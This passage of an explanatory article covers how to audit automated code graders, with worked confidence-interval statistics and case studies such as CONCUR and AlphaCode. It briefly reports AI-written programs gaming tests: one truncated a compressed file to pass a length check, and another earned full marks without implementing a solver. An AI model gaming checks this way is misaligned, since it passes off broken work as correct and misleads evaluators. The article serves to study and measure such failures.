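# Estimating the precision of an automated program grader by manual audit

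## Automated oracles, accepted programs and precision

A benchmark for AI-written code consists of programming tasks and a procedure that decides whether a program solves its task. Software testers call such a procedure an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. A benchmark's oracle accepts or rejects each program as a whole. Most oracles are test suites, but some are analysis tools such as model checkers, or language models that read and judge the program. A model's score depends on how many of its programs the oracle accepts.

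Any of these oracles can accept an incorrect program. To find out how often this happens, researchers read a sample of the accepted programs by hand and report the share that are correct. That share is an estimate of the oracle's precision.

### Why machines do the grading

Comparing a program's text with a reference solution, without running the program, is a poor way to judge correctness, since two correct solutions may hardly share a line. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested this approach in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. They scored their own model's programs with BLEU, a word-overlap measure from machine translation, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. They therefore ran the programs against unit tests, which call a function on a given input and compare the output with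 the expected one.

Reading every program by hand is impractical. Chen and colleagues drew 200 programs per problem to estimate pass rates, which comes to 32,800 programs for one model at one setting. As Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TestJack*, experts would also have to repeat the reading for every new agent, model version and run.

### How a wrong program passes

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, give a small example from HumanEval. The task is to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT wrote a program that amounts to this:

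```python
def common(l1, l2):
    found = sorted(x for x in l1 if x in l2)
    return list(set(found))
```

The last line converts the sorted list to a set, which removes duplicates but does not preserve order. On the benchmark's inputs [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], the program correctly returns [2, 3]. When both inputs are [6, 8, 1], it returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8]. The standard Python interpreter stores a small set in eight slots and puts the whole number n in slot n mod 8 if that slot is free. Numbers below eight therefore come out in order, but 8 goes in slot 0, ahead of the 1. None of HumanEval's own inputs produces output in the wrong order.

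Chen and colleagues report an average of 7.7 tests per problem in HumanEval. Liu and colleagues extended the benchmark to about 764 per problem, and the measured pass rates of the 26 models they tried fell by up to 28.9%. More tests help, but no suite can cover every possible input to a function that takes lists of numbers. Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

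The gap is wider on large codebases. In SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, the oracle runs the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the bug. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) notes that those files may not cover everything else a patch can break.

Sometimes the cause is a simple implementation error. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a released set of correct and buggy programs whose verification step never called the tests for MBPP, another collection of short Python problems. The step therefore passed every MBPP function that loaded, including 252 buggy ones. Once the researchers called the tests, no buggy MBPP program passed. On QuixBugs, the tests did run, but 35 of 40 buggy programs still passed.

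A model checker gets round the shortage of inputs, at a price. Testing explores a finite sample of inputs, whereas a bounded model checker covers every case up to a stated limit, as *Kani* (2026), a paper on a checker for the Rust language, explains. Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, write the method as a formula:

Φ(τ) = E(τ) ∧ ¬P(τ)

Here τ is one possible execution of the program. E(τ) holds if τ can occur within the chosen bounds and model of the program's surroundings, and P(τ) holds if τ has the property under test, such as "no arithmetic overflow". A solver searches for a τ that makes Φ true, which would be a counterexample. If there is none, the property holds for every execution within those bounds and that model, but the result doesn't cover other executions. For example, a check that stops after ten passes through a loop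 can miss a fault that first appears on the eleventh.

The choice of P matters at least as much. By default, such tools check for errors like overflow and invalid memory access, so a function that sorts a list backwards without crashing will pass unless someone has specified ascending order. The specified property can also be wrong. Kolyakov and colleagues found 35 small checking programs with such errors among 2,005 verification set-ups in 24 open-source projects. The same limits apply to the model checker that *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) uses as an oracle for multithreaded programs.

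Behind all of this lies a mismatch between the written task and the checks. Yao and colleagues express it with sets. Let B(T) be the behaviour that the tests pin down, B(P) the behaviour that the task requires, and B(G) the behaviour of the benchmark's own reference solution. In a well-formed task

B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G).

An accepted program is guaranteed to agree with the task only on B(T), so it can have defects anywhere in B(P) outside B(T). In one case reported by Yao and colleagues, a program had to produce a compressed snapshot, but the tests compared only lengths. The AI-written program passed by cutting the end off a valid compressed file until the comparison came out true, which left the file invalid. They used AI agents to search 4,487 accepted attempts on five recent benchmarks for such violations and found them in 34.4%. The share ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset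 of SWE-bench screened by professional developers, to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, though the latter figure is based on only 28 accepted attempts.

### Precision, recall and the two-by-two table

As an example with invented counts, suppose a benchmark collects 1,000 programs and someone knows which of them are correct, though in practice no one ever does.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
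| Oracle accepts | 480 | 20 | 500 |
| Oracle rejects | 120 | 380 | 500 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, which here is 480/500, or 96%. The 20 wrong programs in the top row are false accepts. They make up 20/500, or 4%, of accepted programs, and this share always equals 100% minus the precision. Recall is the share of correct programs that the oracle accepts, which here is 480/600, or 80%. Of the 500 rejected programs, 120 (24%) are correct.

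The oracle accepts 20 of the 400 wrong programs, or 5%. This rate is easily confused with the 4% false-accept share, but its denominator is all wrong programs, while the share's is all accepted programs. The share can therefore change even when the rate doesn't. If the same oracle, still accepting 80% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones, grades 1,000 programs from a weak model that gets only 100 right, it will accept 80 correct programs and 45 wrong ones. Its precision drops to 80/125, or 64%. Precision thus depends on both the oracle and the programs it graded, and a figure from one set of models may not carry over to another.

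The literature uses opposite terms for nearly the same error. Huang and colleagues use "false positive" for a wrong program that passes, while *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026) uses "false negative" for a failed test that the oracle reports as passed. The term "false accept" avoids this ambiguity.

Barr and colleagues use two stricter terms, soundness and completeness, which they define against a ground truth, an oracle that always gives the right answer. A real oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. For whole programs, soundness means 100% precision and completeness means 100% recall. Barr and colleagues add that an oracle cannot in general be both, and that nobody can know the ground truth outside trivial cases. When no automated oracle is adequate, the last resort is a person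 who knows what the software is for, which is why a manual audit is used.

### What a sample of accepted programs leaves out

An auditor who samples only accepted programs, the top row of the table, can estimate precision but not recall. If 96 of 100 sampled programs are correct, estimated precision is 96%, which implies about 480 correct programs among the 500 accepted. Recall would then be 100% if none of the 500 rejected programs were correct, but about 50% (480/960) if 480 of them were.

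In *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) counted the correct and incorrect programs among both those an oracle admitted and those it rejected. The oracle admits a program if the program and the tests written for it by the same model meet some formal requirements and run without failure. The researchers treated a program as correct if it passed HumanEval's extended test suite. Of 128 attempts by a Qwen-family model, the oracle admitted 80, of which 4 were incorrect, and rejected 48, of which 43 were correct. Precision was therefore 95% and recall 76/119, about 64%. With a second model, gpt-oss-120b, it admitted 100 programs (7 incorrect) and rejected 28 (20 correct), for a precision of 93% and a recall of about 82%. Part of the loss came from how the oracle loaded the code. When the researchers let the tests import the program as a separate module,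 the oracle admitted 20 of the 43 correct Qwen programs it had previously rejected. An audit of only the 80 admitted programs would have shown the high precision but not the 43 correct programs that were rejected.

Auditors can also sample rejected programs. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), where one AI agent plants a bug and another tries to repair it, two authors reviewed 50 repairs that had failed only the hidden test for the planted bug. They judged 45 to be real failures, 3 to be legitimate repairs and 2 to be ambiguous, so about 6% of the sampled rejections were mistaken.

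An oracle can also be tested on cases built with known correct labels. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports 1,200 such cases, on which the oracle accepted 3 invalid outputs and rejected 6 valid ones. These counts cover both kinds of error, but precision depends on the mix of valid and invalid cases, which the builders chose, so the result does not show what share of accepted programs would be correct when real models submit the work.

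### The steps of an audit

A manual audit of precision runs in this order.

1. Fix the standard of correctness. Before anyone reads a program, the auditors write down what it must do to count as correct, and what they will do where the task is vague.
2. List the accepted programs. This list is the sampling frame, and the estimate applies to the programs on it and to no others.
3. Draw the sample. The auditors decide how many programs to read and what chance each one has of selection.
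4. Review. One or more people judge each program against the standard.
5. Reconcile. Where reviewers disagree, some procedure has to turn their verdicts into one label.
6. Estimate. If every program had the same chance of selection, the estimate is the number correct divided by the number reviewed, and it should come with a margin of error.

The first step is to decide what counts as a correct program. It is easy to skip, and skipping it can seriously distort the estimate. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a fluid-dynamics task on which a 134-line program earned full marks without simulating anything. The program evaluated the exact solutions printed in the task description and reported a fixed zero for one of the diagnostics. The task did not require a real solver. A reviewer who keeps to the letter of the task might accept most of that program,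 while a reviewer who thinks the task was about writing a solver would fail it. Even if both read carefully, they will report different precisions.

A larger test suite cannot simply replace the written standard either. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, examined 2,821 cases in which a program passed MBPP's original tests but failed a much larger added suite. Under written rules, with human rulings on the disputes, only 47.57% counted as verified wrong code. The same caution applies to the counts from Usami and colleagues above, where "wrong" means failing the extended suite. Tests can also be wrong. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) prints an MBPP problem with a test that expects the wrong answer.

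The second step also has problems, such as duplicates. The MBPP part of the code-review data mentioned earlier contains 533 pairs of programs, but only 91 distinct programs labelled correct. Someone who samples from the 533 pairs will read some programs several times and may overestimate the evidence in the sample.

### Four views of the audit

People who agree on these steps still disagree about how much each one requires. Some think benchmark developers can read a hundred or so accepted programs themselves, report the share they confirm as correct, and reasonably trust the oracle on that basis. Others consider an audit a sample survey, so they think its result means little unless every program had a known chance of selection and the estimate has a margin of error. Others doubt the reviewers as well as the oracle, and would test the reviewers on programs whose correctness the auditors already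 know. Some researchers would rather search for errors directly than sample at random, because much of the effort in reviewing a random sample goes to correct programs.

The practical disagreements are over which programs to sample, whether reviewers may know which model wrote a program and what the oracle decided, whether one reviewer is enough, and who decides when two reviewers disagree. Another question is how much a precision figure, which comes from one row of the table, bears on a benchmark's scores and rankings.

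## The view that a small audit by the benchmark's authors is enough

Benchmark authors can audit their own oracle before they publish any scores. If the share of correct programs in their sample is high, they treat the oracle as fit to use. Otherwise they fix it. On this view, the figure only has to be accurate enough for them to distinguish a usable oracle from a broken one.

### Why a small audit might be enough

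A benchmark's authors usually know its tasks better than anyone else. Huang and colleagues built CONCUR, their benchmark of multithreaded Java programs, from a standard textbook whose code is mostly fragments. For each problem, two of them listed what a complete program would have to do, merged their lists, took disagreements to a third author and wrote a full reference solution. An outside reviewer would have to repeat much of that work before judging any program.

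Review also takes a lot of work. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes that finding an input that breaks a wrong contest program is often no easier than solving the problem. A reviewer who passes a program as correct has to be satisfied that no such input exists. Having two people read all 829 of CONCUR's accepted programs would have required 1,658 reviews, compared with 230 for the sample that Huang and colleagues drew.

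A small sample is also quite good at exposing a bad oracle. If a share p of the accepted programs is wrong, the probability that a random sample of n of them contains no wrong program is about (1 − p)ⁿ. If a tenth are wrong, a sample of 50 will miss all of them only about 0.5% of the time.

The same formula works for any one kind of error. An error that occurs in 5% of accepted programs will be absent from a sample of 115 about 0.3% of the time, but one that occurs in 1% of them will be absent 31% of the time. The argument is therefore strong for gross and common errors but weak for rare ones.

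Finally, the reviewers get the wrong programs themselves as well as a percentage, so they can see what the oracle overlooked and perhaps repair it. CONCUR is a good case for judging how much these advantages matter, because Huang and colleagues describe both their oracle and their audit in some detail.

### What CONCUR's oracle checks

CONCUR has 115 tasks, 43 of which come from the textbook. Huang and colleagues had Google's Gemini model write three variants of each, checked the variants by hand and kept 72, which are based on 24 of the original problems. Every task sets a small number of threads and loop passes, because the number of cases a model checker must explore grows very quickly with both.

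The researchers asked 23 models for one program per task, for a total of 2,645 programs. To pass, a program had to compile under Java 8 without outside libraries, and then Java Pathfinder, a model checker, had to find nothing wrong with it.

Threads take turns in an order that can change from run to run, and a fault may appear in only a few of the possible orders. Java Pathfinder works through the orders systematically instead of trying whichever one a single run happens to produce. Add-ons called listeners watch for particular faults along the way:

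- a deadlock, where threads wait for each other's locks forever
- a data race, where threads read and write the same variable without coordination
- starvation, where a thread never gets to run
- an exception that the program doesn't handle.

Another listener counts threads. Huang and colleagues included it because models often chose thread-safe data structures and then did all the work in one thread. Such a program runs without errors but doesn't do what the task asked.

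The oracle rejects a program on any report, or if Java Pathfinder itself crashes or runs out of resources. But the search goes at most ten times as deep as its search of the reference solution, and a timer stops it (after nine seconds in the configuration that Huang and colleagues print).

829 programs passed, or 31%. The procedure doesn't compare a program's output with the correct output, so a program with wrong results can pass as long as its threads coordinate properly.

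### How the authors reviewed 115 programs

Huang and colleagues drew 115 of the 829 programs at random, requiring the sample to cover all models and problems. Two authors reviewed each program independently. They discussed their disagreements and brought in a third author when they couldn't settle one.

In the first of three stages, the reviewers compared the program's structure with the reference solution, looking for the required classes, methods and shared data. They accepted different names and a different arrangement of the code.

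Next they read the main method, where a Java program starts, to see whether the threads worked together. The program had to create several threads whose operations overlapped and acted on the same objects.

The last step was a checklist drawn from the prompt, which covered points such as the number of threads, the required locks and how the threads interact (for example, one fills a queue while another empties it). A program that missed any item counted as wrong, even if it ran without errors.

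The reviewers confirmed 106 programs and found 9 wrong, for a precision of 92.2%. If every accepted program had been equally likely to be selected, that would suggest about 65 wrong programs among the 829. The nine errors were of four types.

| Error | Programs | Why the oracle could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong values passed between threads | 4 | The threads coordinate correctly, and nothing states what the values should be |
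| Threads ended improperly | 2 | Work can stop early, or go unfinished, without an exception |
| No interaction between threads | 2 | Threads that share nothing cannot race or block each other |
| Incomplete class definitions | 1 | A class can compile without everything the task requires |

Huang and colleagues print one of the programs whose threads never interact. Shortened, it looks like this:

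```java
public static void main(String[] args) {
    Thread t1 = new Thread(() -> {
        ServerStatusBeforeSplit ssb = new ServerStatusBeforeSplit();
    });
    Thread t2 = new Thread(() -> {
        ServerStatusBeforeSplit ssb = new ServerStatusBeforeSplit();
    });
    ExecutorService ex = Executors.newFixedThreadPool(2);
    ex.submit(t1);
    ex.submit(t2);
    ex.shutdown();
}
```

The task calls for threads that coordinate through a shared object of the class `ServerStatusBeforeSplit`. In this program, each thread creates its own object, so the threads don't interfere with each other but also keep no shared record.

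Each listener is correct to report nothing. The program has more than one thread, so the thread count is fine. It has no data race because the threads share no variable, and it cannot deadlock because neither thread touches the other's object, so neither waits for the other's lock. The program is wrong because each thread has its own object, and this same mistake removes most of the faults that Java Pathfinder can detect. To repair it, the programmer would create one object before the threads start and pass it to both.

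Huang and colleagues call this pattern prevalent, although it accounts for only two of the nine errors, while wrong values account for four. In both cases the oracle lacks a statement of what the program should achieve. Java Pathfinder can check such statements, called assertions, if someone writes them into the program. Huang and colleagues suggest inserting them automatically in future versions.

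This is the small audit at its best. Nine wrong programs were enough to find a blind spot and to suggest a remedy.

### What the 92% leaves open

Huang and colleagues conclude from the audit that their framework gives consistent and reliable results. The audit supports only the narrower claim that most of the programs accepted from these 23 models were correct in the judgment of the people who wrote the tasks. Huang and colleagues plan to keep adding models to a public leaderboard, but the audit provides no evidence about programs from models it didn't include.

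The reviewers must have known that every program they reviewed had passed, since the sample held no others. Huang and colleagues do not say whether the reviewers also knew which model had written each program. They also do not report how often the two reviewers disagreed before talking, so readers cannot tell how many of the 106 confirmations were close calls. The paper gives no confidence interval for the 92.2%.

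In their limitations section, the same authors call the figure "recall", but it cannot be recall because the sample included none of the 1,816 rejected programs, some of which may well have been correct. Huang and colleagues concede that a crash in Java Pathfinder can be inconclusive, but they count the program as wrong because the checker finishes on the reference solutions.

The authors' familiarity with the tasks can also lead them to repeat their own mistakes. They compared programs with reference solutions they had written themselves. If two authors misread a textbook problem when they wrote its solution, they are likely to misread it again when they review other people's attempts. The checklist offers some protection because it comes from the prompt, but the same group also wrote the prompts.

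### Three audits of other machine verdicts

Researchers have audited other kinds of machine verdict at a similar scale. Most of their figures are higher than CONCUR's, partly because of what the reviewers had to check.

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *MOSAIC-Bench*, studied whether a series of three ordinary-looking work requests can lead an AI coding agent to build a security hole into a web application. Their oracle starts the finished application and runs a scripted attack on it. They audited verdicts of "vulnerable", so a real hole here corresponds to an accepted program that is correct. They took 20 such verdicts from each of the five most common classes of weakness, ran the attack again on a fresh copy, and inspected the response to check that the attack had a real effect, such as leaking data or raising a user's privileges, and had not succeeded only because of a quirk in the test set-up.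 The audit confirmed all 100 verdicts.

A successful attack is direct evidence of a hole, while a pass from Java Pathfinder means only that a search found nothing, so it is not surprising that verdicts based on attacks hold up better under review. Steinberg and Gal had also discarded many candidate tasks because the attack worked only some of the time.

However, the five classes Steinberg and Gal audited cover only 80 of the benchmark's 199 series of requests, and they audited none of the other 26 classes. They also left out verdicts of "secure". They argue that the oracle does not systematically miss the weakness in those cases, because each attack script has worked at least once on their own reference build. That is reasonable, but an agent might build the same weakness in a slightly different form, perhaps with another field name, and the script could fail to find it.

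Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Prime*, audited labels rather than programs. They had collected 350 logs of AI agents training other models. Language models had extracted 90,738 records of decisions from those logs and labelled each by type and quality. The researchers drew 400 records at random. Two annotators judged each record separately, and a third settled disagreements. They accepted 395 records as properly identified decisions, 398 of the type labels and 390 of the quality labels.

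Zheng and colleagues report the agreement figures that are missing for CONCUR. Their annotators disagreed on two, one and three records respectively, and Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was between 0.80 and 0.87. But the annotators could see each label and the model's reasons for it, and only had to accept or reject the label. The researchers also correctly note the recall problem: they sampled only existing records, so they cannot estimate how many decisions the models overlooked.

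The reviewers had a harder job in the audit reported in *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The dataset has 6,913 pairs of cases about matters such as benefit eligibility or contract terms. In each pair, the second case differs from the first by an edit to the evidence. Labels record whether the evidence still meets a given condition and what decision follows under the rules. Three people independently reviewed 400 random pairs without seeing the labels for the edited cases, then discussed their disagreements.

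Their final answers matched the label for the condition in 363 pairs (90.75%) and the label for the decision in 385 (96.25%). The two figures differ because a wrong label for a condition often doesn't change the decision. For example, if an applicant must be both resident and employed but is unemployed, the decision is no whether or not the residence label is right. Anyone relying on these labels needs to know which figure applies to their intended use.

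Zhang and colleagues give an interval for each error rate and are careful about what the rates mean. The reviewers took the labels of the original, unedited cases as given, so they would not have caught errors in those labels. The rates describe the data before the researchers corrected the errors they had found, not the finished data.

They had separately checked another 400 pairs with a model's help. That sample included a pair from each of 349 groups of related cases, plus extra pairs from kinds of edit that were under-represented or prone to error. They say this check "supports error discovery, not an unbiased estimate of label accuracy". Both checks covered 400 pairs, but only the random one produced a usable estimate of accuracy, so the number of items reviewed is a poor guide to what an audit can support.

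### AlphaCode's fifty programs, and what followed

An early and much smaller audit is perhaps the best argument for reading a few programs by hand. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) presented a system for solving programming-contest problems and a new collection of such problems, CodeContests. To find out how often tests passed wrong programs, they took 50 problems from each collection they compared, all solved by one of their models, and read one accepted solution per problem.

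On HumanEval, 30% of those solutions were wrong. The share was 60% on APPS, an older collection, and 62% on a raw version of CodeContests. Li and colleagues then made new tests by altering existing inputs, kept those on which 30 correct programs gave the same output, and dropped problems that still had too few tests. The share of wrong solutions fell to 4%. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop from 31 programs in 50 to 2.

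The 4% depends on what counts as a failure, however. Contest problems come with time and memory limits, and many accepted programs gave right answers too slowly. When Li and colleagues counted those as failures too, the share rose to 46% even with the new tests, and precision fell from 96% to 54%.

These figures are now out of date. Contest websites keep large archives of human submissions marked as correct or incorrect, and later researchers have used them to check the tests. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 1.72 million such submissions against the CodeContests tests. On more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems, the tests passed at most a tenth of the correct submissions. Many of the tests broke the problem's rules for valid input, and the collection could not handle problems with several right answers.

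Li and colleagues could not have found this by reading accepted programs, because the fault was in what the tests rejected. They also drew their sample from a validation set of 117 problems, while nearly all of CodeContests is training data. A small audit can be right about the programs it covers and still miss a large fault elsewhere in the benchmark.

Other researchers have used the archives to build benchmarks. *AetherCode* (2025) required its tests to pass every correct submission collected and reject every incorrect one.

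Shi and colleagues measured several test collections on 2,000 problems and found that the CodeContests tests rejected only 76% to 78% of the wrong submissions. This need not contradict the 4% above, because the new figures are percentages of all wrong programs, not of all accepted ones, and because people wrote these submissions. But if half the submissions were correct, precision on the ordinary problems would be only about 81%.

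Shi and colleagues then had an AI agent write inputs aimed at particular wrong programs. When they added these to the tests from *CodeContests+*, the rejection rate rose from about 85% to 96%. They also kept a manual audit, in which expert contest programmers inspected 600 of the new inputs and found them all valid.

Archives like these exist for contest problems. CONCUR has nothing comparable for its tasks, which is a fair reason for its authors to read programs themselves. The marks in the archives can also be wrong, because they come from the contests' official tests. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes an AI judge, ARBITER, that found an input that made a program fail despite its full marks from the USA Computing Olympiad. The program grouped cows by strategy and then ran a loop whose length was the square of the group's size. ARBITER put all 200,000 cows into one group, so the loop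 needed 40 billion passes and the program ran out of time.

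## The view that an audit is a sample survey and needs a margin of error

To a survey statistician, the 115 programs that Huang and colleagues reviewed matter only as evidence about the 714 accepted programs that nobody read. The goal is to estimate the precision over all 829, and 106/115 is the estimate. Random selection justifies generalizing from the 115 programs to the 829, and an interval shows how far the estimate could be from the true precision.

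Benchmark papers often leave out the margin of error. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

### From 115 programs to 829

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) separates what the reviewed items establish by themselves from what random sampling adds. Even if the CONCUR reviewers were right about all 115 programs, the other 714 could all be wrong or all be correct, so the precision could be anything from 12.8% (106/829) to 98.9% (820/829), and reading the 115 programs more carefully wouldn't narrow that range.

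Random selection makes very unrepresentative samples improbable, and a large sample is no substitute for it. GPT-5 wrote 89 of the 829 accepted programs and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote 78, so reviewers who worked down a list sorted by model score would spend all 115 reviews on those two models and see nothing from the other 21. They could put their count into the same formulas and get an interval that looked just as sound, but it would not apply to the weaker models' programs.

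### The estimate and its standard error

Each accepted program scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The grader's precision, θ, is the average score of all accepted programs. If every accepted program is equally likely to be selected for review, the expected score of a selected program is θ. The expected average of n such scores is also θ, so the share of reviewed programs that are correct, θ̂, is an unbiased estimate of the precision.

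To see how much θ̂ varies from sample to sample, start with a single draw. Its variance is the expected square of the score minus the square of the expected score. Since 0 and 1 are their own squares, this is θ − θ², or θ(1 − θ). Averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

SE = √(θ(1 − θ) / n)

The auditor doesn't know θ, so the textbook method uses θ̂ in its place. For 106 correct programs out of 115, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. In large samples θ̂ falls within 1.96 standard errors of θ about 95% of the time, so the 95% confidence interval, called the Wald interval, is 92.2% ± 4.9 points, or 87.3% to 97.1%.

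The 95% means that if many auditors each drew 115 programs at random from the same list, about 95% of their intervals should contain θ. The interval accounts only for chance variation in which programs are drawn, and treats every reviewer's verdict as correct. This calculation and those below also treat CONCUR's sample as a simple random one, in which every set of 115 programs was equally likely. This is a simplification, because Huang and colleagues required the sample to cover all models and problems.

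### Why the textbook interval fails near 100%

If all 115 programs had been correct, θ̂ would be 1, the standard error would be zero, and the Wald interval would run from 100% to 100%, which would imply complete certainty about 714 programs that nobody had read. With one, two or three errors in 115, the upper end of the interval is above 100%.

The interval also contains the true value too rarely, which is harder to notice. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated small AI evaluations with known success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. At 100 items, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that resamples the data by computer, also fell short of 95%. Based on simulations, Arawjo likewise warns against most bootstrap intervals below 100 items.

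The problem is worse for good oracles. Suppose the true precision is 98% and the auditor reviews 115 programs. The chance of seeing no errors is 0.98¹¹⁵, or 9.8%, and each such sample gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which excludes the true value. A few other samples give intervals entirely below 98%, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true precision about 90% of the time.

The problem comes from using θ̂ to calculate the standard error. If a sample happens to contain unusually few errors, the estimate is too high and the standard error is too small, which makes the interval too narrow.

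### The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals

Wilson's method, from 1927, leaves the unknown θ in the standard error. It keeps every value of θ that would put the observed estimate within z standard errors:

|θ̂ − θ| ≤ z √(θ(1 − θ) / n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in θ, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[θ̂ + z²/2n ± z √(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

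If 106 of 115 audited programs are correct, the interval has a midpoint of 90.8% and a half-width of 5.0 points, so it runs from 85.8% to 95.8%. Among 829 accepted programs, that means roughly 35 to 118 are wrong. The midpoint is below the observed 92.2% because the method pulls it towards 50%, though less strongly as the sample grows. The interval never extends above 100%, and it always has some width unless the sample is the whole list.

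The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities. If X is the number of correct programs in a sample of 115, its lower end is the precision at which

P(X ≥ 106) = 0.025

and its upper end is the precision at which P(X ≤ 106) = 0.025. Anything below the lower end would make a result as good as 106 too improbable, and anything above the upper end would make a result as poor as 106 too improbable. For independent draws, the method contains the true value at least 95% of the time at any sample size. For CONCUR it gives 85.7% to 96.4%.

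Both take a few lines of Python:

```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest

audit = binomtest(k=106, n=115)
audit.proportion_ci(0.95, method="wilson")  # 0.858 to 0.958
audit.proportion_ci(0.95, method="exact")   # 0.857 to 0.964
```

Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson intervals because Clopper–Pearson intervals are usually wider than necessary. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calls the extra width modest and finds that Wilson's coverage can drop to 89% in an extreme case, with 11 items and a true rate of 95%. For an audit of about 100 programs, the choice makes little difference. Clopper–Pearson is safer for claiming a minimum precision because its coverage guarantee doesn't depend on an approximation.

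Published audits report such intervals. Landowska, Kłopotek and Zhang (2026), in *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland*, had people check 480 newspaper articles that a keyword filter had flagged as being about uncertain economic policy. The reviewers confirmed 70.2%, with a Wilson interval of 66.0% to 74.1%.

Intervals can also show that a very small audit is enough to compare two sets of tests. For AlphaCode's improved tests, with 2 wrong solutions in 50, Wilson's formula gives a range of 1% to 13% for the true share of wrong solutions, so the reported 4% is a rough figure. For the old tests, with 31 wrong in 50, the range is 48% to 74%, far above the range for the improved tests.

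### When the sample is a sizeable part of the list

The standard error above assumes independent draws, as if an auditor might draw the same program twice. Auditors normally draw without replacement, and each program they read leaves one fewer to be unsure about. If the list contains N programs, the standard error becomes

SE = √(θ(1 − θ)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1))

The second fraction is the finite-population correction. It is close to 1 when the sample is a tiny part of the list and falls to zero when the auditor has read the whole list. *A bootstrap analysis for finite populations* (2018) repeats the usual advice to apply it once the sample reaches 10% of the list. CONCUR's sample is 14%, and the correction reduces the standard error from 2.5 to 2.3 points.

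O'Neill (2021), in *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval*, shows how to build the correction into Wilson's formula. The auditor keeps θ̂ but replaces n with an effective sample size:

n* = n(N − 1)/(N − n)

For CONCUR, n* is about 133. The table compares the results.

| Method | Precision | Wrong programs among 829 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook (Wald) | 87.3% to 97.1% | 24 to 106 |
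| Wilson | 85.8% to 95.8% | 35 to 118 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 85.7% to 96.4% | 30 to 119 |
| Wilson with finite-population correction | 86.3% to 95.6% | 36 to 113 |

O'Neill also gives an interval for the unread items alone, with n(N − n)/(N − 1) as the effective sample size. This is the interval to use for estimating how many wrong verdicts remain after the nine known ones are corrected. For the other 714 programs, it gives a precision of 85.2% to 96.0%, or about 28 to 106 wrong programs.

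The correction is right for estimating the oracle's precision over these 829 programs. The uncorrected interval is appropriate for estimating its precision on fresh programs from the same models, because the 829 are then only a sample themselves, and even reading all of them would leave some uncertainty.

### Audits that find no errors

If the true precision is θ, a random sample of n programs contains no errors with probability θⁿ. The lowest precision that such a result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence is the one at which this probability equals 5%:

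θⁿ = 0.05, so θ = 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses the same calculation for side effects that no patient has yet had. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the upper limit on the share of wrong programs is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends to surgeons for samples above 30.

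The same calculation gives the sample size an auditor needs to support a given claim. For a claim of more than 90% precision, the sample size is the smallest n for which 0.9ⁿ is below 0.05. This is 29, since 0.9²⁸ is 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ is 0.047. For more than 95%, it is 59, since 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048.

| Reviews, all correct | Precision is above (one-sided 95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 86.1% |
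| 29 | 90.2% |
| 59 | 95.0% |
| 100 | 97.0% |
| 299 | 99.0% |

The first row applies to each class of weakness in the MOSAIC-Bench audit. If Steinberg and Gal chose the 20 verdicts at random, the result for any one class supports a precision above 86%, which is good but far from perfect.

These limits are one-sided, so the whole 5% risk is that of overstating the precision. The two-sided intervals above split the risk between the two ends, so 59 reviews without an error give a lower limit of 93.9% by either the Wilson or the Clopper–Pearson method. An audit report should state which kind of limit it uses.

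*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) notes that the limits are slightly conservative for a short list. The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. If all 115 sampled CONCUR programs had been correct, the exact upper limit would be 19 wrong programs among the 829, compared with 21 from the formula above.

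If one program among 59 is wrong, the lower limit falls from 95% to about 92%. An auditor who wants to allow for one error and still support a claim of more than 95% precision has to plan 93 reviews from the start.

### How many programs to review

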